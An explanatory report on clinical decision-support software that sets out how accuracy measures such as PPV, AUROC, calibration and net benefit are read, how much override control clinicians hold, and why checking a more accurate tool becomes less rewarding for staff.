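# Predictive Performance and Human Control in Clinical Decision-Support Systems

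## Clinical decision support, accuracy measures and clinician control

A clinical decision-support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a particular patient. It uses data such as diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, scans and written notes to inform decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug, order a scan or call a senior doctor to the bedside. In most arrangements, a clinician still makes the decision, so what happens to the patient depends on both the quality of the output and how much control the clinician has over its use. These two factors can also affect each other.

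### From drug rules to language models

The simplest systems apply an if-then rule. A drug-interaction check compares a new prescription with the patient's medication list and shows a warning if the combination is dangerous. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a viewpoint article from Utrecht, gives a stricter example: a rule that blocks a prescription for the diabetes drug metformin if the patient's kidneys work poorly.

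Risk scores combine facts about a patient into a number. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues) describes QRISK3, which uses 21 facts to calculate a patient's percentage risk of heart attack or stroke within ten years. Hospital wards use scores that change from hour to hour. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. It takes 97 inputs, including breathing rate, blood pressure, laboratory values and nurses' notes on oxygen. Whenever a new observation enters the record, the software recalculates the patient's risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

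Some systems read medical scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that highlights regions of a head scan that may contain a bleed and attaches a probability. Others use language models, which take in and produce text. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, one of the systems in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in everyday language. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of respondents used AI to summarise research and standards of care. Literature summaries fall outside the strict definition of a CDSS because they don't concern a particular patient.

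About seven in ten US acute-care hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, most commonly to predict the course or risks of inpatients, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 55% used AI to help interpret images and 54% used it for clinical decision support, which was counted as a separate category. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI inside the electronic health record in 2024. The corresponding figure for 2025 is 57%, but some of that drop may be due to a difference in counting, since Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know" and Richwine and colleagues treated them as non-users. Both surveys asked one well-informed person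 per hospital, typically in the information technology department, what the hospital had. They did not measure how often nurses or doctors look at the output or act on it.

### What "accurate" means for a deterioration alert

In the survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 reported that they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. "Accuracy" can refer to several measurements, which can give conflicting results.

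In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 50 will deteriorate, meaning that they will need intensive care or die unless someone intervenes. This 5% rate is realistic, because Churpek and colleagues estimate that up to 5% of hospitalised patients deteriorate, and deterioration occurred in 4.6% of the 111,346 hospital stays in the data behind *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*. The hospital installs an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

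| | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert fires, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it does not fire, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Both are calculated from patients' outcomes, which nobody knows at the time of the alert. A nurse who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that concern patients who will deteriorate. Here the PPV is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false despite the tool's high sensitivity and specificity.

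False alerts outnumber true ones because deterioration is rare. Ten percent of the 950 stable patients is 95 false alerts, while 80% of the 50 deteriorating patients is only 40 true ones. On a healthier ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, for a PPV of 7.5%.

Plain accuracy, the share of cases that the tool gets right, is also misleading when the event is rare. If silence counts as a recommendation to carry on as before, the alert is right for 40 plus 855 patients, a standalone accuracy of 89.5%. A tool that never fired would be right for 950 patients, or 95%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) warn against plain accuracy in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, partly because the rarer the event, the easier it is to beat a useful model by calling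 everyone low-risk.

What the comparison leaves out is that a missed deterioration costs far more than a needless trip to the bedside. That difference in cost ought to fix the alert threshold, the predicted risk at which the alert fires. Suppose the hospital would accept up to nine needless bedside reviews for each one that finds a deteriorating patient. The matching threshold is a risk of 10%, because at that risk one review in ten is worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which subtracts false alerts from true ones at this exchange rate:

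net benefit = (true alerts ÷ patients) − (false alerts ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where t is the threshold. With t at 10%, each false alert counts for one-ninth of a true one, and the example gives 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029. In other words, the alert is worth as much as one that found 29 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The tool that never fires scores zero, and an alert for every patient would score below zero.

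Few developers seem to set thresholds this way. Gray and colleagues found that of 130 deployed systems that learn from data, only 35 had papers explaining how the system sorts patients into categories, and 17 of those 35 used an arbitrary cut-off.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. At a score of 93 or more out of 100, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a PPV of 9.0%; at 97 or more, sensitivity fell to 38.6% and PPV rose to 14.2%. These figures look much worse than those of the invented alert, but the PPVs measure different things because Churpek and colleagues counted every recalculated score, a median of 46 per hospital stay, whereas the example counts each patient once.

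The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a model's performance without needing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. eCARTv5 reached 0.834. The invented hospital has 50 × 950, or 47,500, pairs of one deteriorating and one stable patient. The 40 deteriorating patients who triggered the alert all scored above the 855 stable patients who did not, so at least 72% of the pairs are ranked correctly. The 10 missed patients all scored below the 95 false alarms, so at least 2% are ranked incorrectly. The order of the remaining pairs depends on the scores behind the alert, so models with an AUROC anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98 could produce this same table. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a model's AUROC alone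 how many alerts its nurses will receive.

The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 20% risk should deteriorate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the ranking would be the same, but the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive cancer operation. Calibration matters particularly to a clinician who wants to weigh the model's number against her own impression of the patient, because she can do so only if the number is a real probability.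 A raw eCARTv5 score of 93, for example, is not a 93% risk.

### The parts and degrees of clinician control

None of these measures describes what the clinician may do with the output. Clinician control means a clinician's authority, information, time and skill to accept, change or reject a recommendation before it takes effect. A decision to act against the recommendation is an override. The definition is close to the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight of AI in general, where the person in charge needs both the understanding to see that action is necessary and the causal influence to carry it out. (What the law means by oversight is a separate matter.)

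For the deterioration alert, authority means that the nurse can decide a patient does not need the rapid-response team and have that decision stand. Information includes the reasons for the alert as well as the patient's condition. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that a wearable sensor on her ward flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, which left her little to judge by. The time needed is easy to underestimate. If a proper bedside check takes ten minutes, the 135 alerts take 22.5 hours of nursing time, almost 16 of them spent on the 95 patients who were stable. Skill is the ability to tell those patients from the other 40 at the bedside.

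Hospitals can build the same alert into clinicians' daily work in different ways, and the most revealing difference is what happens if the clinician does nothing.

| Degree of control | The deterioration alert in this form | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | A nurse opens a page to see the patient's risk | Care goes on as before |
| Interruptive alert | A warning blocks the screen until the nurse responds | The warning stays; no treatment starts |
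| Default order that a clinician can cancel | The system orders blood tests and a rapid-response visit | The tests and the visit go ahead |
| Review after the fact | The system sends the team; a physician audits the calls a week later | The visit has already happened |
| Action without review | The system adjusts the patient's oxygen, and nobody routinely checks | The adjustment stands |

Real systems occupy most of this range. ChatEHR gives advice on request. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, a central monitoring team sends interruptive alerts to bedside staff. Policy requires the staff to evaluate every alert, though they may reject its conclusion. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half are false. At the far end of the range, an implantable defibrillator delivers its shock without human approval, although a clinician keeps some control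 by adjusting the settings in advance. A pilot project in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, and physicians' associations have objected to the loss of human oversight.

Review after the fact is on the list, but by the definition above it gives no control over the decision under review. A senior radiologist who audits last month's head scans can have the tool retrained or withdrawn, which protects later patients. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects the current patient's report.

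How much control clinicians have depends little on how sophisticated the software is. The metformin rule is a single line of logic, yet it leaves the prescriber less discretion than a language model that responds only when prompted.

### A right to override that nearly failed

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse, citing the alert, told him to go ahead, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and changed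 the treatment.

Scientific American reports that the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. Manila Bulletin's earlier *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids instead. Both accounts seem to rely on Hart's own telling, and the hospital would not comment on the case, so the clinical details are uncertain. Both give the same sequence of alert, protocol, objection, instruction to comply and rescue by a third person.

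The hospital states that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams, so on paper a clinician could always override it. Hart had the information, the skill and just enough time to do so, but he lacked the authority to overrule a protocol and a superior, so the patient's safety came to depend on who was within earshot. Gaube and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of human control" for arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A formal right to override fits that description whenever using it amounts to insubordination.

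The software's prediction may have been correct. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis, but if she did, the standard treatment was still dangerous for her, and improving the model's AUROC would not have helped.

### The model, the arrangement and the decision

Accuracy is a property of the model, measured on particular patients and, for most of the measures above, at a particular threshold. Control is a property of the working arrangement: who sees the output, what happens by default, how long they have and whose word counts. Patients feel neither directly. They feel the decision that the two produce together. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue for the same separation when they ask researchers to treat predictions, final decisions and outcomes as distinct objects of study, because models with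 good accuracy on their training data sometimes fail to improve anyone's outcome. Poor accuracy, of course, remains a problem in its own right. They cite an external test of a sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of health records, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all inpatients. (Epic says that its model has improved outcomes in clinical studies and that a second version performs better.)

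Suppose that two hospitals install the hypothetical deterioration alert. One shows the risk on request, and the other automatically orders blood tests and sends the rapid-response team unless someone cancels. Both start with identical tables of true and false alerts. The 95 stable patients with false alerts will mostly be left undisturbed in the first hospital, but in the second they will get blood tests and a visit from the team unless a nurse has the authority and time to cancel. The 40 true alerts do no good in the first hospital if nobody opens the page. In both hospitals, the 10 missed patients depend on staff who still look closely at patients without alerts and who resist automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a clinician uses the tool, reflects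 all these effects and can be higher or lower than the 89.5% that the alert achieves alone.

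## When the power to override raises or lowers accuracy

Joint accuracy depends on how often the tool is right and on how well the clinician chooses when to disagree with it. Consider a two-way recommendation, such as whether to call the rapid-response team, that is right in a share a of cases. The final decision is right if the tool was right and the clinician went along with it, or if the tool was wrong and she overrode it. The harmful override rate, w, is the share of right recommendations that she replaces with a wrong decision, so the first route accounts for a(1 − w) of all cases. The correct override rate, d, is the share of wrong recommendations that she replaces with the right decision, so the second route accounts for (1 − a)d. Together:

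joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

If she never overrode, joint accuracy would simply be a. The difference is (1 − a)d − aw, the errors she corrects minus the errors she introduces, and it is positive only if

d ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the tool is right, which climb steeply as the tool approaches perfection.

Suppose a clinician corrects half of the tool's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides a tenth of its right answers (w = 0.1). If the tool is right 80% of the time, then in 100 cases she corrects 10 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrides 8 of its 80 right answers. Joint accuracy is 82%, two points better than the tool alone. If the tool is right 95% of the time, she corrects 2.5 errors per 100 cases but wrongly overrides 9.5 right answers. Joint accuracy is 88%, seven points worse than the tool alone. Her overrides have no net effect on accuracy when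 the tool is right five-sixths of the time, or about 83%. Holding d at 0.5 for both tools favors the clinician, because people tend to check a more accurate tool less.

The clinician's diagnostic skill enters the formula only through d and w. If she overrides the tool every time she disagrees with it, joint accuracy equals her unaided accuracy, so she improves on the tool only if she is the better diagnostician. A weaker diagnostician can still improve on a stronger tool, but only if she chooses well which disagreements to act on.

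The hypothetical deterioration alert is right for 89.5% of patients, or odds of about 8.5 to 1, and a nurse with these override rates would lower joint accuracy to 85.8%. But her overrides raise accuracy when the alert fires and lower it when it does not. When the alert fires, it is right only 30% of the time. By dismissing half of the 95 false alerts and a tenth of the 40 true ones, the nurse corrects 47.5 decisions and makes 4 correct ones wrong. When the alert does not fire, it is right for 855 of 865 patients. Calling the team for half of the 10 missed patients and a tenth of the 855 stable ones would correct 5 decisions and make 85.5 correct ones wrong. The nurse can therefore dismiss alerts fairly freely but needs strong evidence before calling the team for a patient without an alert, at least if all errors are equally serious.

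### Costs, private information and shared errors

They do not cost the same. At the hospital's exchange rate of nine needless bedside reviews for each deteriorating patient found, dismissing 47.5 false alerts saves 47.5 reviews, and dismissing 4 true ones costs the equivalent of 36. The nurse still comes out ahead, though by much less than the count of right decisions suggests. If she dismissed 6 true alerts instead of 4, accuracy would still rise, but the harm, equivalent to 54 reviews, would exceed the saving. Overrides can therefore raise accuracy and leave patients worse off. (The weighting does not rescue her calls about silent patients, since 5 rescues are worth 45 reviews and cost 85.5.)

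The formula also takes d and w as given. Both can depend on private information, meaning anything the clinician knows that the tool does not. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw below his patient's collarbone may have been an example. Private information raises d, and it can also lower w, because a clinician with a specific reason to disagree is less likely to be disagreeing by mistake.

Overriding is less useful when the clinician and the tool make the same errors. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases and a clinician working alone is right in 80 of them. If her 20 errors include all 10 of the tool's, she cannot correct any of them. If they include none of the tool's, she could in principle correct all 10. Her unaided accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a hospital cannot tell from the two accuracy figures alone how many of the tool's errors she could correct.

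### When the pair beats both members

Researchers call it complementarity when a person with a tool outperforms both the person alone and the tool alone. Augmentation is the weaker result that the pair outperforms the person alone. It is enough to justify a tool where the law or ethics requires a human decision. People who argue that a clinician and a tool are better together usually mean complementarity.

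In experiments up to mid-2023, human-AI pairs on average outperformed people working alone (augmentation) but not the better of the two working alone (complementarity). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, expressing each as Hedges' g, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. The pairs scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below the better member alone. They scored 0.46 above the better member when that was the person, and 0.54 below it when that was the AI.

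That is roughly what the break-even condition predicts, although a pair can still outperform a strong tool if people choose their overrides well. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people usually don't, because those who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the pair 69%, so the overrides did more harm than good. In classifying bird images, people alone were 81% accurate and the pair 90%. The AI erred in 27 of every 100 cases, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors to gain those 17 points.

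The explanation remains a hypothesis, and the average combines very different experiments. Participants were doctors in some and students or online crowdworkers in others, and the results varied far more than chance would produce. All the experiments predate the language models in the trials below. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no detectable difference on average, which is still useful for hospitals to know.

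### A Bayesian account of help and harm

A perfectly rational clinician could never lose by seeing a recommendation, since she could always ignore it. Any loss must come from using it badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into an identity, which holds for squared error and similar measures of loss:

gain from assistance = value of the tool's new information − penalty for misusing it

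"New" here means new to the clinician using the tool. A tool can perform very well on its own and still add little for a specialist who has already found the same evidence in the same scan.

In their example of high-value information, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. The physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, too low to start treatment. If they work from separate evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83%. If both flags rest on the same blood test and always coincide, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, but a physician who counts it as independent confirmation will believe the chance is 83% and start treatment. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

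To work out when correlation neglect does more harm than the tool does good, Amin and colleagues model the clinician and the tool as drawing on a common pool of clues. Overlap is the share of the tool's clues that the clinician already has. Precision, the inverse of the variance of the error, measures how informative each party's evidence is. If overlap is below one half, even a weak tool helps a clinician who neglects correlation. Above one half, a weak tool makes her worse, and assistance starts to help only once the tool's precision exceeds

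(p + h) × (2 × overlap − 1)

where h is the precision of the clinician's evidence and p that of the background knowledge she starts with, such as how common the disease is. A second threshold marks the point at which the tool alone does better than the pair. The table gives both for three levels of overlap, with p and h set to 1.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | The pair is best | Tool alone is best |
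|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Tool precision up to about 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Tool precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to about 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Tool precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

With 67% overlap, the pair is best only while the tool is roughly as good as the clinician, and with 75% or more, the pair is never best. In this model, a tool that keeps improving always reaches a point where the clinician's input lowers accuracy. That conclusion assumes that she never learns how much of the tool's evidence she already has. A rational user's input never lowers accuracy, so training or a better display could shift the point at which a clinician's does. Amin and colleagues leave the measurement of overlap to future work, so nobody can yet tell where a real ward falls in this table.

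### Radiologists with a chest X-ray model

The most detailed test of these ideas is in radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI used only the image. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers scored everyone against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who saw the image and the history.

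The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not improve their performance on average, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Performance improved in some cases and worsened in others, and these effects cancelled out. Assistance helped when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but did harm when its prediction fell in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

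Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating to these readings and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. The first mistake alone cannot make a radiologist worse with the AI than without it, because she still adjusts her estimate in the right direction, though too little. The second can, because she counts the same evidence twice, as with the blood test. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings reached an AUROC of 0.88, so combining them offered a small gain. Given how the radiologists behaved, the researchers calculate that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

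Later work on the same data found slightly more favourable results. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, counted a reading as right if the radiologist and the expert panel fell on the same side of 50%, and covered 15 findings where the main analysis by Agarwal and colleagues covered two. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists gained more if they were less accurate than equally well-calibrated colleagues, or if their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of equally accurate colleagues. The second finding fits the idea that good overriding depends on knowing when you are likely to be wrong. Both associations are small, at about half a percentage point per standard deviation, and have not been shown to be causal. An earlier analysis by Yu and colleagues of 140 of the radiologists, which Martin summarises, found that unaided performance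 did not consistently predict who would benefit.

### Physicians with language models

A language model's output is closer to a colleague's opinion than to a probability, and physicians can question the model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The physicians with GPT-4 scored two points higher, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than both groups.

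In a sister trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 physicians what to do next for a patient, a question that often has several defensible answers. Here GPT-4 did help, raising scores by 6.5 points after statistical adjustment, and its users spent about two minutes longer on each case. Graders gave credit for good answers but deducted nothing for bad ones, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

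In a later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently, and the system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did clearly better with the system than with traditional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own.

| Trial | Clinicians with usual resources | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
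|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis (mean accuracy) | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |

Two of the three trials found augmentation and none found complementarity. In the second and third trials, the difference between the assisted clinicians and the AI alone could have been due to chance.

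The trial in the first row cannot establish that the 25 physicians overrode correct answers from GPT-4. The researchers' 92% came from a prompt they had refined over several attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts, so some may never have seen the answer that GPT-4 gave the researchers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Poor prompting, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions are all untested explanations, and only the last is a harmful override.

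*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, comes closer to isolating the effect of the override because the physicians received a finished draft. It tested g-AMIE, a system that interviews a patient by text and then drafts a note with proposed diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Experienced primary care physicians edited each draft as they saw fit and decided whether to send the message, without knowing whether a machine or a human had written it. Other physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. Edits to g-AMIE's drafts improved diagnostic quality in 4 scenarios (6.7%) and reduced it in 13 (21.7%).

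When the same kind of reviewer edited drafts by less experienced physicians, whose diagnoses were weaker, the edits helped in 20% of scenarios, and quality tended to rise. The reviewers were equally skilled, but the drafts had more errors to find, which corresponds to a lower value of a in the formula. The study is clearly limited as evidence about ordinary practice because the review procedure was new to the physicians, and Vedadi and colleagues write that the design probably underestimates clinicians. Some edits also only shortened the notes, such as by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, so not every change was a clinical disagreement.

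More recently, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024 preprint; final version in *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with physicians on real emergency patients. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reviewers who did not know the source judged the diagnoses in 76 emergency department cases. At triage, when staff first assess a patient, o1 was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that o1 was compared with two experienced physicians and worked only from the electronic records available at the time.

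This part of the study gives a value for a but not for d or w, because nobody overrode the tool. At 67.1% accuracy, the odds that o1 is right are about 2 to 1, so a physician would improve on it if she corrected its errors at more than about twice the rate at which she replaced its right answers with wrong ones. With a tool that is 95% accurate, that ratio would have to exceed 19 to 1. A physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would lower accuracy to between 50% and 55%.

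### Whether bedside information rescues the override

A good objection to most of these results is that they come from testing clinicians without their main advantage. A physician reading a written case cannot examine the patient, ask another question or notice that the family looks frightened. Goh and colleagues make this point about their own diagnostic trial, in which clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case before GPT-4 saw them, and the physicians had no clinical setting to draw on. Such trials may therefore overstate a and understate d, and both errors would make overriding look worse than it is. eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* adds that emergency doctors act on details that may never appear clearly in a record.

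The reply is right that the trials cannot measure the value of private information, because a written case gives the physician and the model the same facts. The o1 study removes the objection about tidy summaries, since it used real records and the model's lead was largest at triage, when the records held the least information. But its physicians were also working from the record. The overseers of g-AMIE had a transcript and a note, and they could ask for a follow-up consultation but could not question the patient before deciding.

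Missing information does not explain everything, though. In the first trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone, even though both had the same facts. The problem may have been in the prompting or the overriding, and it is not clear that seeing the patient would have fixed it.

The chest X-ray experiment tests the reply more directly, because the researchers gave some radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked. The history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the expert panel's verdict, an improvement of a little under one percentage point. If private information were what assisted clinicians needed, the AI's predictions should have helped radiologists with the history more than those without it, but Agarwal and colleagues found no detectable difference. However, the radiologists had only a written history, and the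 expert panel that set the standard had not seen the patients either, so the experiment could not measure the value of anything visible only at the bedside. A model that reads the whole record, as o1 did, would also have the history, which would shrink the radiologists' advantage.

None of these studies, then, measures how much a clinician at the bedside adds to a modern tool, but the formula does put a limit on it. When a tool is 95% accurate and a clinician's knowledge of the patient lets her catch every one of its errors (d = 1), she still lowers joint accuracy if she wrongly overrides more than 5.3% of its right answers. If she catches half of the errors, the limit is 2.6%. Seeing the patient therefore has to make her more selective as well as better informed, and bedside impressions can also mislead. With a tool this accurate, a vague sense that the patient looks fine rarely justifies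 an override, but a specific, relevant fact that the tool did not have may well do so.

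## Why more accurate tools get less checking

The correct override rate, d, depends on how closely a clinician examines each case before accepting the recommendation, although the break-even condition treats it as fixed for each clinician. Close examination takes time and attention that she could spend on something else. A clinician who finds an error in one case out of five will probably keep looking, but one who finds an error in one out of two hundred may well stop, and then she catches none of the remaining errors.

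Automation bias, the usual name for this result, covers two kinds of mistake. A nurse makes an error of commission if she sends the rapid-response team to a plainly stable patient because the deterioration alert fired. Walking past one of the 10 missed patients because no alert fired is an error of omission. Much of this behaviour is what one would expect from a sensible person with too little time, although the word "bias" suggests a flaw in her reasoning.

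### What a check is worth

Suppose that checking a recommendation costs the clinician c in effort, and that a right final decision is worth B to her. B can include the patient's welfare, her reputation and her fear of a lawsuit as well as any money. A check improves the decision only if the tool is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − a of cases, and if she then finds the error, which she does at a rate d when she looks. Ignoring harmful overrides for the moment, checking pays if

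B × (1 − a) × d > c

As a tool becomes more accurate, users gain less from checking its output. The effort that checking takes depends on the task. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, users defer to an AI more readily when its output is harder to verify.

In the invented hospital, 865 patients have no alert. Checking each of them for ten minutes would take 144 hours and find at most 10 deteriorating patients, so finding each one would take more than 14 hours of nursing. If the vendor improved the alert so that it missed 5 patients instead of 10, the time per patient found would double to almost 29 hours. The nurse would do better to spend her time on the 135 patients with alerts, where a check has a 70% chance of exposing a mistake by the tool.

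The hospital can reasonably leave patients the tool doesn't flag to the ordinary ward round. It accepts nine needless reviews for each deteriorating patient found, but reviewing unflagged patients would mean about 85. A hospital can therefore be right to check a more accurate tool less.

Clinicians stop checking a tool too soon when an error harms the patient more than it harms them. For example, if a check takes 1 unit of effort and catches half of the tool's errors, a clinician for whom a right decision is worth 20 units stops checking once the tool is more than 90% accurate. If a right decision is worth 200 units to the patient, the checks should continue until the tool reaches 99%. Between 90% and 99% accuracy, checks would be worth the effort, but the clinician has no reason to make them.

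She need not misjudge the tool for this to happen. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a user who can either accept the AI's answer or work the case out for herself. A rational user accepts if

chance that the AI is right ≥ chance that she is right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If the effort equals a tenth of the combined reward for being right and penalty for being wrong, a physician who would be right 90% of the time accepts the answer of a tool that is right 81% of the time, even though she knows both figures.

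People do seem to make less effort when they expect a tool to be right. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants made less effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. A clinician who looks less carefully but still clings to her first impression loses some of the benefit of both her own observation and the tool.

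### The price of vigilance

A hospital could try to raise B with a bonus for every right decision. Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest bonus that makes a check worthwhile:

B > c ÷ [(1 − a) × d]

If the cost of a check (c) and the share of errors it catches (d) stay fixed, the minimum bonus is proportional to 1/(1 − a), where a is the tool's accuracy. If a check catches half of the errors, the bonus must exceed 20 times the cost of a check when the tool is 90% accurate and 200 times the cost when it is 99% accurate. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

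The bonus is so expensive because most of it is paid for cases the tool gets right on its own. At 99% accuracy, a radiologist who never opens a scan collects 99 bonuses in 100 cases, and checking every scan would earn her only half a bonus more. Harmful overrides reduce the gain from a check further, to (1 − a)d − aw, which is the same difference that determines whether overrides raise joint accuracy. Where it is negative, no bonus is large enough to make checking worthwhile for her, and the hospital should not want to offer one, because the checks would do more harm than good (if all errors are equally serious).

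More complex bonuses do not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that for workers who care only about average pay, any linear payment for accuracy must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the tool's error rate. They also prove that the payment grows without limit as errors disappear under any payment rule based on the accuracy of the finished work, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall scores. In this general case, the proven minimum growth is slower. The payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which only doubles between 90% and 99% accuracy.

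*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists what an organisation might rationally do instead: delay adopting the tool, rely on the tool alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable tool that keeps its staff engaged. A hospital that chose the less reliable tool would have to justify that choice to an injured patient.

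Yin and colleagues propose to reward error-finding directly. The employer makes the AI give a deliberately wrong output on a small share of tasks whose right answers it already knows, and pays a bonus to workers who correct them. The worker can't tell in advance which tasks these "sentinels" are, so she has to look at all of them. In the simplest version of the theory, the share of errors that she catches equals her effort e, effort costs her e²/2, and she chooses

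e = share of sentinel tasks × bonus

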